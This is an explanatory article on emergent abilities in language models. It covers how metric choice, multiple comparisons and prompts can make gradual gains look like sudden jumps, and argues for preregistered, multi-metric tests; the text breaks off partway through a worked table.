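# Preregistered predictions and multiple metrics in the search for emergent abilities of machine-learning models

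## How the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers usually build models in families that share one design but range in size from a few million adjustable numbers (called parameters) to hundreds of billions. As the models in a family get larger, their average prediction error falls along a regular curve, but their scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing until the largest sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent.

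Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", and to the thought that enough change in quantity brings a change in kind. On a graph of score against scale (parameters, training compute or the amount of training text), an emergent ability looks like a flat line near chance that, past a threshold, climbs to well above chance.

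Arithmetic was the first well-known case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, reported a "significant jump" in arithmetic between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on a similar mix of problems for two model families. Scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

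The size at which a model gains an ability can vary from one model family to another. On 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did little better than guess, Google's later PaLM model beat chance with 62 billion. Better training data may be the reason, but nobody has run the experiment needed to find out.

The definition has two parts, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) call sharpness and unpredictability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A steep curve can be predictable if somebody has the right formula for it, and a gentle one can surprise everyone if nobody made a forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that many readers conflated the two parts and took the steep graphs as evidence that nobody could forecast abilities at all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language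 Models*, by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), follows complexity researchers who use a stricter definition. They require evidence of a new internal mechanism, and consider an abrupt benchmark curve neither necessary nor sufficient. Most of the dispute, though, is about benchmark curves, and so about emergence as Wei and colleagues define it.

### Tokens, loss and scores

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The per-token probability, p, is the probability it assigns to the correct token. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of p, averaged over a text. It is zero if every correct token has a probability of 1, and large if those probabilities are close to 0.

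A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or score to scale. It is often a power law, which means that multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor.

Benchmarks mostly report coarser metrics than loss. Exact match is 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so neither metric gives partial credit for a near miss.

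### A smooth loss and a steep score

Schaeffer and colleagues make a claim about fixed outputs. Keep the same answers from the same models, change only the rule for scoring them, and the jump may go away. To see why, take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters N, and suppose that the loss per token follows a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The precise form does not matter much, and the authors use it only as an illustration. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, undoing the logarithm gives that probability:

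p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Nothing abrupt has happened yet.

Now set a task whose answer is L tokens long, such as a sum with L digits, and score it by exact match. Every token has to be right. If each one is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is

exact match ≈ p^L

Then score the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. Each of the L positions is wrong with probability 1 − p, so

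expected token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Edit distance changes linearly with p, while exact match changes with p to the power L. The table below shows both for a five-token answer. Its second column gives the model size at which p reaches each value, using an exponent of −0.5 chosen only for illustration.

| Per-token success p | Model size N | Exact match, p^5 | Expected edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
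|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7c | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.1c | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.9c | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 90c | 0.59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, the model makes one fewer mistake per answer. Exact-match accuracy rises by about 3 percentage points in the first step and 42 in the last. A researcher who had only the two smallest models and tested each on a hundred sums would typically see no correct answers from one and about three from the other, and could easily conclude that models of this kind cannot add.

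Raising p(N) to the power L multiplies the loss inside the exponential by L. Under a power law, that has the same effect as replacing c with a larger constant, c·L^(1/|α|). So on a logarithmic size axis, the five-token curve has exactly the same shape as the one-token curve but is shifted to the right. With the exponent above, models must be 25 times larger to reach the same height. Under this model, exact match shifts the flat lower part of the curve into the range of sizes that people have actually trained, so models there seem to lack the ability until the curve rises and it seems to appear. The edit-distance curve also has a flat lower part, but at smaller sizes.

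The paper's appendix gives the expected edit distance as L(1 − ε), where ε is the per-token error rate. That is the expected number of correct tokens, and the expected edit distance is Lε. The main text uses the probability of success and is correct, but the appendix of the conference version by Schaeffer and colleagues repeats the error. Even the corrected formula is approximate, because surplus and missing tokens add edits, and an output with the right digits shifted by one place can differ from the target at all five positions while being only two edits away.

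Even without a long answer, a multiple-choice question can produce a sudden jump in score, because a model gets credit only when it gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability on the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51 across three models. The multiple-choice grades are 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. With two options, it reduces to the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, and it improves gradually from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24. Averaging the grades over many questions makes the jump more gradual, unless most of the questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

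### What Wei and colleagues had already checked

In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make gradual gains look like emergence. They also looked at cross-entropy loss on six tasks where the LaMDA family seemed to show emergence. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. On all six, the small models were getting better, because the loss improved across model sizes at which the task score stayed near chance.

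"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" still calls the metric "at best an incomplete explanation" for sudden jumps in ability. Abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require the model to produce a long string. On three tasks that ask for written answers, performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count stretches of text that the output shares with a reference answer.

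Schaeffer and colleagues have a fair reply to both points. The multiple-choice grade is a step function, so classification tasks have the same problem. A score that gives partial credit can also be nonlinear. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum and BLEU both fell steeply when the per-token error rate rose slightly, for instance from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU takes a geometric mean over matching runs of one, two, three and four tokens, so an output with no matching run of four scores zero, however well it matches otherwise.

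Wei and colleagues also remarked that they could not tell from the smoothly falling loss at what model size the task score would take off, and this is harder to answer. The formula p^L links the two in principle, but using it requires knowing p at the larger size and trusting the formula. On the tasks with written answers, the loss curve itself bent at about the size where the score rose, an early hint that some jumps also show up in continuous scores.

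### The tests on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested three predictions from their argument on GPT-3, the model family behind the original arithmetic claim. First, performance should improve smoothly with model size when measured with a linear or continuous metric. Second, a larger test set should show that small models score above zero even on exact match. Third, as answers get longer, exact match should fall roughly geometrically and edit distance should rise roughly in proportion to length.

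In March 2023 OpenAI's public interface offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two worked examples and then had to multiply two 2-digit numbers or add two 4-digit numbers. On exact match, answers of four or five digits gave the familiar picture of nothing followed by a leap. On token edit distance, the same outputs improved steadily from size to size. With extra test problems, all four models scored above chance on exact match too. Length had about the effect that the formulas predict. (The authors also went through published BIG-Bench results, where claimed emergence turned out to cluster on a handful of metrics.)

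This test is strong because it applies different scoring rules to the same model outputs. Any difference between the resulting graphs must therefore come from the scoring rule, not from the models.

It is less certain that the curves are smooth. Each curve has only four points, and the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26. The model with 13 billion parameters, the size at which the published GPT-3 jumps begin, was not among the four. So few points cannot rule out a bend between them. The predictions also specified only the direction and rough shape of the curves, not a score that the largest model had to reach.

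### Jumps made on purpose

If scoring alone can produce a jump, researchers should be able to create one deliberately by choosing the right metric. The authors did this with image models, which they chose because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt transitions in vision.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs. The squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new score, the share of test images whose error lies below a fixed cutoff. With cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly, at a network size that the new score gave no way to predict.

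Two further experiments used an all-or-nothing rule. Small transformers (the architecture behind language models) learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and their accuracy on single images rose gradually with size. When a sequence counted as correct only if the model classified every image in it correctly, the rise became sudden. A convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed the same sudden rise when it had to classify all K digits in a set of K correctly. The p^L formula applies here too, and it is better justified for MNIST than for arithmetic because separate test images are independent of one another.

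These experiments show that a cutoff or an all-or-nothing rule is enough to make gradual improvement look like a jump, but they cannot show that this caused any particular jump in the language-model literature.

### Where the simple formula fails

The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that all tokens are equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote and in the appendix that neither assumption holds. They keep the approximation because its curves look like the published ones.

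Arithmetic shows both failures. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits and measured accuracy at each position of the answer. The first and last digits were correct more than 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10% in the middle of the longer products, so a single value of p does not describe accuracy across the whole answer.

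Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that Llama 2-13B predicted the last digit of a product better when given the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For products of two five-digit numbers, the model gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13 when it wrote the answer unaided and 0.43 when it was given the correct earlier digits.

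The two failures, uneven difficulty and dependence between digits, push exact match in opposite directions. If a model's success rates on three digits are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, cubing their mean of 0.67 predicts an exact-match rate of 0.30, but multiplying the three rates gives only 0.09. Uneven difficulty therefore makes perfect answers rarer than they would be if every digit had the average error rate. Dependence of the kind that Gambardella and colleagues observed makes them more common, because a model that has been right so far is more likely to get the next digit right.

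Errors in newer models are not independent either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts in all. They report that the formula for independent errors fits their data poorly. They propose instead that small errors build up across the context and produce a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5, on letter replacement, integer addition and a multiplication task from quantum mechanics. They rejected independent errors for all 19 combinations of model and task that they fitted. Accuracy stayed high for short sequences and then fell faster than any constant error rate per step would allow.

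The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues largely survives these results. Both studies lengthen the task for a fixed model, whereas the argument concerns increasingly large models on a fixed task, usually only a few tokens long. In the fits by Hou and colleagues, each extra step multiplies the error rate per step by a factor between 1.003 and 1.10. At five steps, the rate is between 1% and 46% above its starting value, which is too small a change to alter the broad shape of the curve. A score that falls faster than p^L is also further from linear than p^L, which leaves more room for artifacts. However, p^L can't serve as an exact forecast. Predicting the exact match score that a smooth improvement would produce on a real task requires measuring how errors at different positions are correlated.

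In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the conference paper they weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they say they are not claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. In the later one, they allow that some jumps may be real, for instance because the power law breaks at some scale, while others come from the metric. They also acknowledge there that outsiders could not test PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, three model families with claimed emergent abilities.

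Exact match is a reasonable metric. A bank transfer with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so the steep curve may be the one that matters to someone who relies on the answer. Edit distance instead measures how close the same outputs are to the correct answer.

### Choosing the score after seeing the results

So researchers can report exact match if they hope for a jump or edit distance if they hope for a smooth curve, and either graph would be accurate.

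Researchers have the same freedom to choose a metric throughout predictive modelling. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people will share a social-media post. With the same data and model specification, the model is right close to 100% of the time about whether a post will reach ten shares, but explains only around 35% of the variation in the number of shares. The first figure is so high because few posts reach ten shares, so "no" is nearly always the right answer. A researcher who had tried both metrics and was under pressure to show a success would have an incentive to publish the first.

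Preregistration is the standard remedy. Before seeing any results, the researcher writes down the hypotheses, metrics and analysis, and files the document with a service that dates it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) separates exploratory work, which looks for patterns and needs no registration, from confirmatory work, which tests a pattern already specified. Most emergence claims began as exploration, when someone noticed a striking curve among many. If nobody chose the metric beforehand, a reader can't tell whether a jump or a smooth line comes from the model family or from the choice of metric.

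## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Choosing the metric in advance helps, but the claim "this ability emerges in large models" is still too vague to test. If the score stays flat, a defender of the claim can say that the ability might appear in a larger model, and if the score rises gradually, that other questions or another prompt might show a jump. A result can count against the claim only once the researcher has specified which models, task and prompt it covers, and how sudden the rise has to be.

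### The parts of a testable claim

In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) attribute emergence to a combination of model family, task, metric and prompt, not to a model alone. A testable claim also needs a scale axis and a null hypothesis, which is the smooth curve that the scores would follow if nothing unusual happened. Finally, the researcher must set in advance the minimum departure from that curve that will count as a jump.

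Suppose a family has models with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Each model sees two worked examples and then adds two four-digit numbers, and the researcher scores the answers by exact match. The claim is that accuracy stays below 5% up to 30 billion parameters and exceeds 40% at 100 billion, and that a forecast from the four smaller models, made by a method named in advance, falls at least 25 percentage points short of the largest model's score. A score of 20% at 30 billion would refute the first half. If the forecast is 38% and the largest model scores 45%, the second half fails because the rise was steep but predictable.

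O'Brien and colleagues specified most of these parts in their test of CodeGen1-Multi, a family of code-writing models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. Their null hypothesis was that scores plotted against the number of parameters would follow a straight line. They would call an ability emergent if the points lay more than 0.10 from the line on average. They chose this threshold before testing by generating artificial smooth and abrupt curves and picking a value that roughly separated them. They found no emergence in bug fixing, translation from Java to C# or writing descriptions of code changes, each tested on 100 cases.

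The procedure is sound, but the test is weak. Suppose that the three smaller models score 0 and the largest scores 60%. The largest model lies far to the right of the others, so the fitted line tilts up to meet it, and the average distance is only 0.07. The test would miss the jump. The largest model would need more than 83% to cross the threshold, or more than 68% on the root-mean-square distance that the researchers also used. On a logarithmic parameter axis, the same four scores lie 0.18 from the line on average and would count as emergent. (The paper's worked example also contains a slip: scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 give an average distance of 0.0012, as its results table has it, and not 0.032.)

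So the choice of axis alone can change the conclusion. The direction of the departure also matters. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the bug-fixing test with altered code, two results crossed the threshold, both because the largest model did worse. That model began its answers with a comment on a separate line, and the test setup kept only the first line.

A straight line is also a poor null hypothesis for exact match, because steady per-token improvement already produces a curved exact-match score. Rejecting the straight line then shows only that exact match is nonlinear, which was already known. A better null is the curve that smooth per-token improvement would produce under the chosen metric. Even with that null, the CodeGen exact-match results could not show whether an ability appears abruptly or gradually, because the models almost never produced an exact match at any size.

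### Why sharpness and unpredictability need separate tests

A researcher can judge sharpness from the curve's shape once all the scores are in, but to test unpredictability, someone has to make a forecast from the smaller models before looking at the larger ones. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other. If three models score 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, for instance, a straight line predicts 0.42 for the next, and a score of 0.33 would be unexpected even though the change is not sharp.

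Whether a score is predictable also depends on the forecasting method and the data it uses. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) describes statistical models trained on published BIG-Bench results to predict the scores of other combinations of task and model family. These statistical models did better when their training data included similar tasks or similar families. They often predicted scores that were too high, and in several cases they forecast an emergent ability that did not appear. Because a bad forecast can make any ability look emergent, a claim of unpredictability has to specify the forecasting method and the data it may use.

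### Measuring sharpness with the emergence score

To look for jumps in BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a formula from the benchmark's creators. Let y₁, y₂, … be the scores of the models in a family, in order of size. Then

emergence score = sign(arg max y − arg min y) × (max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The numerator is the range of the scores, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. The denominator is the typical change in score between models of neighbouring size. Because one very large change hardly affects the median used in the denominator, a single leap among small changes gives the ratio a high value.

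| Scores, from smallest to largest model | Median step | Emergence score | Range divided by root-mean-square step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 1.8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.60 | 0 | undefined (division by zero) | 1.7 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 2.1 |

The rows that begin 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0, 0, 0 could come from the same four models. If two models have true success rates of 1% and 2%, a test with ten questions will usually record zero for both. Coarse measurement can therefore change an emergence score from 60 to infinity. Noise can also lower the score. Suppose three small models guess on a four-option test and get 0.22, 0.28 and 0.24, while the largest model gets 0.85. The emergence score is then 10.5. With perfect measurement, the small models would all have scored 0.25 and the emergence score would be infinite.

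The score also depends on how many models the family has. Ten models that improve in equal steps score 9, while the series 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90, which Berti and colleagues give as an example of an abrupt rise, scores 8.5. They write that Schaeffer and colleagues counted only scores above 100 as emergent, but the text of the May 2023 preprint does not state this cutoff. Berti and colleagues find 100 too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify, but their own example scores below 20.

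The formula also doesn't use the sizes of the models. If a score were exactly proportional to the number of parameters, its emergence score on the four GPT-3 models from the arithmetic tests would be 32, because the largest model is so much bigger than the next largest.

For these reasons, no single cutoff suits every study. A researcher can simulate the null curve many times, using the actual model sizes and number of test questions, and compute the emergence score each time. If the null curve is right, a cutoff that only 1% of the simulations exceed has a false-positive rate of about 1%. If computing the score often requires dividing by zero, the test set is too small for this measure.

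BIG-Bench calls this measure breakthroughness and pairs it with linearity, which identifies tasks where performance rises steadily with scale. The last column of the table shows one way to measure linearity, by dividing the range by the root-mean-square step. A single leap does affect that step, and the result is highest when all the steps are equal. It is defined unless all the scores are the same, but it barely distinguishes the three abrupt series. Berti and colleagues list figure-of-speech detection, naming chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic among the tasks with high breakthroughness, and report that the leaps on these tasks disappeared under metrics that give partial credit.

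### Tests that use more models

A change-point test compares one smooth curve fitted to the scores at all sizes with two curves that have a break between them. If the break improves the fit by more than chance would, the test detects a jump. The researcher must correct for trying every break position, because the best of many positions will always look fairly good. Four sizes are too few, since two straight lines with a break between them can pass exactly through any four points.

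Pooling models from many developers gives more data points. In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) used the scores of 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly open models. The models ranged from 10 million to 180 billion parameters. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a flexible regression curve of log score against log parameter count, adjusting for each model's architecture. They report that none of the curves starts with a flat stage, so the abilities do not emerge suddenly. Several curves waver above about 7 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the largest models score lower than the smallest.

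Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Sun and Wang that covers the same number of models on the same benchmarks and adds 4,569 models on six harder ones. Sun and Wang also found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Gains became erratic beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

These samples are large, but they test a claim about the average model, whereas Wei and colleagues made theirs about particular families. Averaging can hide jumps completely. Suppose three families each jump from 0 to 0.6, one at the second of four sizes, one at the third and one at the fourth. Their average scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which form a straight line. The comparison of LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM showed that families do jump at different sizes. A regression method that favours smooth curves will also tend to blur any jump that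 remains after averaging.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 1,186 models, 63% are fine-tuned (existing models that were trained further), 54% use the Llama architecture, and a fifth have between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues describe no increase on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, across the smallest fifth of the models, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that no curve has a flat stage. They base their finding that large models are less predictable on wavering in the fitted curves, not on failed forecasts.

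### Where the BIG-Bench jumps occur

Schaeffer and colleagues applied the emergence score to combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench. They argued that if large models gain abilities abruptly, a jump should appear under every reasonable metric for the task. If the metric creates the jump, jumps should appear mainly under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics.

Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Because a high emergence score only suggests a jump, the researchers also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. In that list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of the jumps were under two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

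Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric, which the preprint does not report. If multiple-choice grade and exact match supplied 92% of all the scores in the benchmark, 92% of the jumps would be expected to appear under them even if the metric made no difference. Several of the 39 metrics, such as one for gender-minority bias, suit only a narrow kind of task and so had few chances to show a jump. A fair test would compare the share of curves with a jump under each metric.

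Rescoring the same outputs avoids the problem. The researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this comparison and note that one, on Swahili proverbs, had not jumped under the multiple-choice grade either. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the other two tasks but provides little evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

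### How many jumps chance would produce

Anyone who looks through enough curves will find a striking one. The May 2023 preprint lists at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families for BIG-Bench, and puts the total at about a million combinations, but those factors multiply to 88,000. The number of curves that anyone could plot is lower still, because many of the metrics make sense for only a few tasks.

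Suppose that none of the combinations contains a real jump, and that the test wrongly reports one 1% of the time. The expected number of false positives is then

88,000 × 0.01 = 880

If a test has a 1% false-positive rate, a search over a million combinations of model family, task and metric with no real jumps would produce about 10,000 false jumps. A researcher who tests only one family, with one metric on each of 220 tasks, should still expect about two false jumps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 89%.

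A short test can easily have a false-positive rate of 1%. A model that guesses on 20 four-option questions has a 1.4% chance of getting at least ten right. If that happens to the largest model while the smaller ones stay near 25%, the graph will seem to show an ability emerging at scale. Lucky guessing cannot explain the best-known cases, such as GPT-3 getting 80% of three-digit sums right. The risk is greatest for modest jumps on short multiple-choice tests, and when people identify jumps by eye, because the error rate of that method is unknown.

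A standard correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. Keeping the chance of even one false positive across 88,000 tests below 5% means limiting each test's false-positive rate to about 1 in 1.8 million. Many real jumps of moderate size would not meet that standard.

### Searching on one set, confirming on another

An easier approach is to separate the search from the test. In the exploratory stage, the researcher may try any task, metric or model family, and draws up a short list of hypotheses. In the confirmatory stage, the researcher tests only those hypotheses, with everything fixed in advance, on data that played no part in the search.

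Retesting candidates on fresh data leaves fewer false positives when the list is short. Suppose a search turns up 880 candidates, all of them false. Retesting every one at a 1% false-positive rate would still leave about nine false positives. Retesting only the ten most promising would reduce the expected number to 0.1.

What counts as fresh data depends on the claim. New questions for the same models guard against luck with the original questions, but they do not help if the largest model had an unusually good training run or saw similar questions with their answers during training. To guard against these problems, the researcher needs a model family that someone else trained on different data. The new family may gain the ability at a different size, so the hypothesis must give a range of sizes in advance. Otherwise a jump at any size would count as confirmation, which would again increase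 the number of chances to confirm the hypothesis by luck. New tasks test an even broader claim, such as that jumps are common wherever answers are long.

A researcher who knows the literature has probably seen the published BIG-Bench curves, so a random half of those curves makes a poor confirmation set. New model outputs are safer. If the researcher has to use existing outputs, a colleague can hold back part of the results until the hypotheses are final.

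The threshold for a jump belongs in the same plan. O'Brien and colleagues chose theirs using artificial data, so their real results did not influence the choice. If they had also run the test on an artificial jump from 0 to 60% at their four model sizes, they would have seen that their threshold of 0.10 was too high.

### Fixing the prompt

Each prompt a researcher tries is another chance to find a jump. O'Brien and colleagues used three prompts for bug fixing and five for translation, after finding that ordinary English instructions were nearly useless with CodeGen. They concluded that the prompt affected performance more than model size did.

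A prompt can also change what the experiment measures. Many of the original claims of emergence came from tests that used few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the question. A model can pick up the task from those examples without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than guessing and showed no emergent abilities when the prompt contained no examples, except on two tasks. One tested recall of facts about Hinduism, and the other tested grammar with nonsense words.

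Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the emergence of abilities that involve more than memory or grammar. Berti and colleagues reply that the models are old and that later ones, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, do far better on hard problems. This is a fair warning against applying the result to current models. But a high score from one large model does not show how the ability arose, because showing that requires comparing models of different sizes on the same prompt.

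Whoever is right about newer models, "large models can do this task" and "large models can learn this task from a few examples" are different hypotheses, and which one an experiment tests depends on the prompt. A researcher who tries prompts with and without examples, then reports only the kind that shows a jump, has not tested either hypothesis.

The prompt can also affect how steep the curve is. Berti and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps brought large gains only in models with more than 100 billion parameters. A prompt tuned on the largest model may therefore leave smaller models with scores near zero, and a prompt tuned on the smaller models may flatten the curve.

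The plan should give the prompt's exact wording, the solved examples it includes and their order, and whether the model may reason before it answers. The simplest rule is to use one prompt for all model sizes. If each size gets its own best prompt, the researcher should choose it using questions that are not in the test, and try the same number of prompts for every size.

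## Choosing the metrics

After fixing the models, the task and the prompt in the plan, the researcher has to decide how to score the answers. The choice of metric can create or remove a jump in measured performance, so a study of an emergence claim needs at least three scores for each question: the target metric, a linear proxy for it, and the log-likelihood of the correct answer.

### Three scores for each question

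The target metric is the score the claim is about. It should reflect what counts as success for someone who uses the answer. For a sum, that is usually exact match, and for a program, it is whether the code passes its tests.

The linear proxy is a second score that changes roughly in proportion to the per-token error rate. It has to be computed on the same outputs as the target metric, as in the GPT-3 tests. Token edit distance works for short answers. If an answer consists of separate fields, like a completed form, the share of correct fields is easier to interpret. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) compares this share, s, with exact match, which equals s^k for an answer with k fields. With ten fields, exact match stays below 5% until the model gets 74% of the fields right.

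A researcher can compute the log-likelihood of the correct answer without having the model write anything. The researcher gives the model the question followed by the correct answer and adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to each answer token, given the tokens before it. This score can reveal progress that grading written answers would miss. If the probability of the correct answer rises from one in a million in a smaller model to one in a thousand in a larger one, both models will probably fail all of a hundred attempts, but the log-likelihood rises by 6.9.

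Log-likelihood also avoids the assumption, behind the formula p^L, that errors are independent. Each token's probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens, so the log-probabilities add up to the logarithm of the exact probability that the model will write that sequence when it samples from its own probabilities. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that this probability can understate the chance of success, because a question may have several acceptable answers and a model can build the same answer from different tokens. With GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, "123" can be written as one, two or three tokens. Log-likelihood also tracks exact match less closely when the model always writes the most likely token instead of sampling.

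To compare log-likelihood with exact match, the researcher should convert each question's log-likelihood to a probability before averaging. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.0001 on another, its expected exact-match score is 0.45. Averaging the log-likelihoods before converting gives 0.009.

### What each metric needs and how it can mislead

In the table below, L is the length of the correct answer in tokens and ε is the per-token error rate.

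| Metric | What it needs | Response to per-token error | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Answers only | About (1 − ε)^L | Hides progress on long answers; rejects correct answers in another format |
| Multiple-choice grade | Option probabilities, or the model's written choice | Switches between 0 and 1 when the leading option changes | Hides progress until the correct option leads; rewards lucky guesses |
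| Token edit distance | Answers only | About Lε | Penalises valid rewording; improves when the model learns the answer's format |
| ROUGE | Answers and reference texts | Falls steeply as ε rises from a low level | Rewards shared wording even if the meaning is wrong |
| Brier score | Probabilities of all options | Continuous, but also depends on the wrong options | Improves when a model that is guessing becomes less confident |
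| Probability of the correct option, among those listed | Probabilities of all options | Continuous, but also depends on the wrong options | Can fall while the model gives the correct answer more probability overall |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | About −Lε when ε is small | Improves when the model learns the answer's format; ignores other valid answers |

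Edit distance measured in tokens depends on how a model splits text. If one model treats each digit as a token and another groups digits in threes, a wrong digit in a five-digit sum is one error out of five for the first model and one out of two for the second. Comparisons between model families should therefore count digits or characters.

ROUGE gives partial credit but is not a linear proxy. The BIG-Bench version, ROUGE-L-Sum, can combine an output's partial matches to several reference texts. Schaeffer and colleagues repeat an example from the original ROUGE paper in which a five-word output shares two words with one reference and three with another, and gets credit for four different words. Combining matches this way disproportionately favors models that already make few errors.

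A smooth improvement in a proxy does not prove that a model has gained the ability. Suppose a small model answers a five-digit sum with a 20-token sentence that contains no correct digit, while a larger one writes five random digits. The edit distance falls from 20 to at most 5, though neither model can add. Log-likelihood has the same weakness. If a model learns that the answer to a four-option question is always A, B, C or D, the probability of each letter might rise from 0.01 to 0.25. The log-likelihood of the correct letter then improves from −4.6 to −1.4, even though the model gives each wrong letter the same probability as the correct one.

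For each metric, the plan should give the score of a model that has learned the answer format and nothing else. Only an improvement beyond that score is evidence of the ability.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

On multiple-choice tests, accuracy and log-likelihood come from the same probabilities, yet accuracy is much harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in the calculation where the predictability disappears. The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option over the model's whole vocabulary and goes through three steps:

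1. Undo the logarithm to get p(correct), the probability of the correct option over the whole vocabulary.
2. Divide p(correct) by the total probability of the listed options. The result, q(correct), is the correct option's share. This step is called renormalisation.
3. Compare the shares to get the multiple-choice grade. The average grade is the accuracy.

The Brier score replaces the last step. It adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

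An invented example shows what can happen on one four-option question as models grow.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
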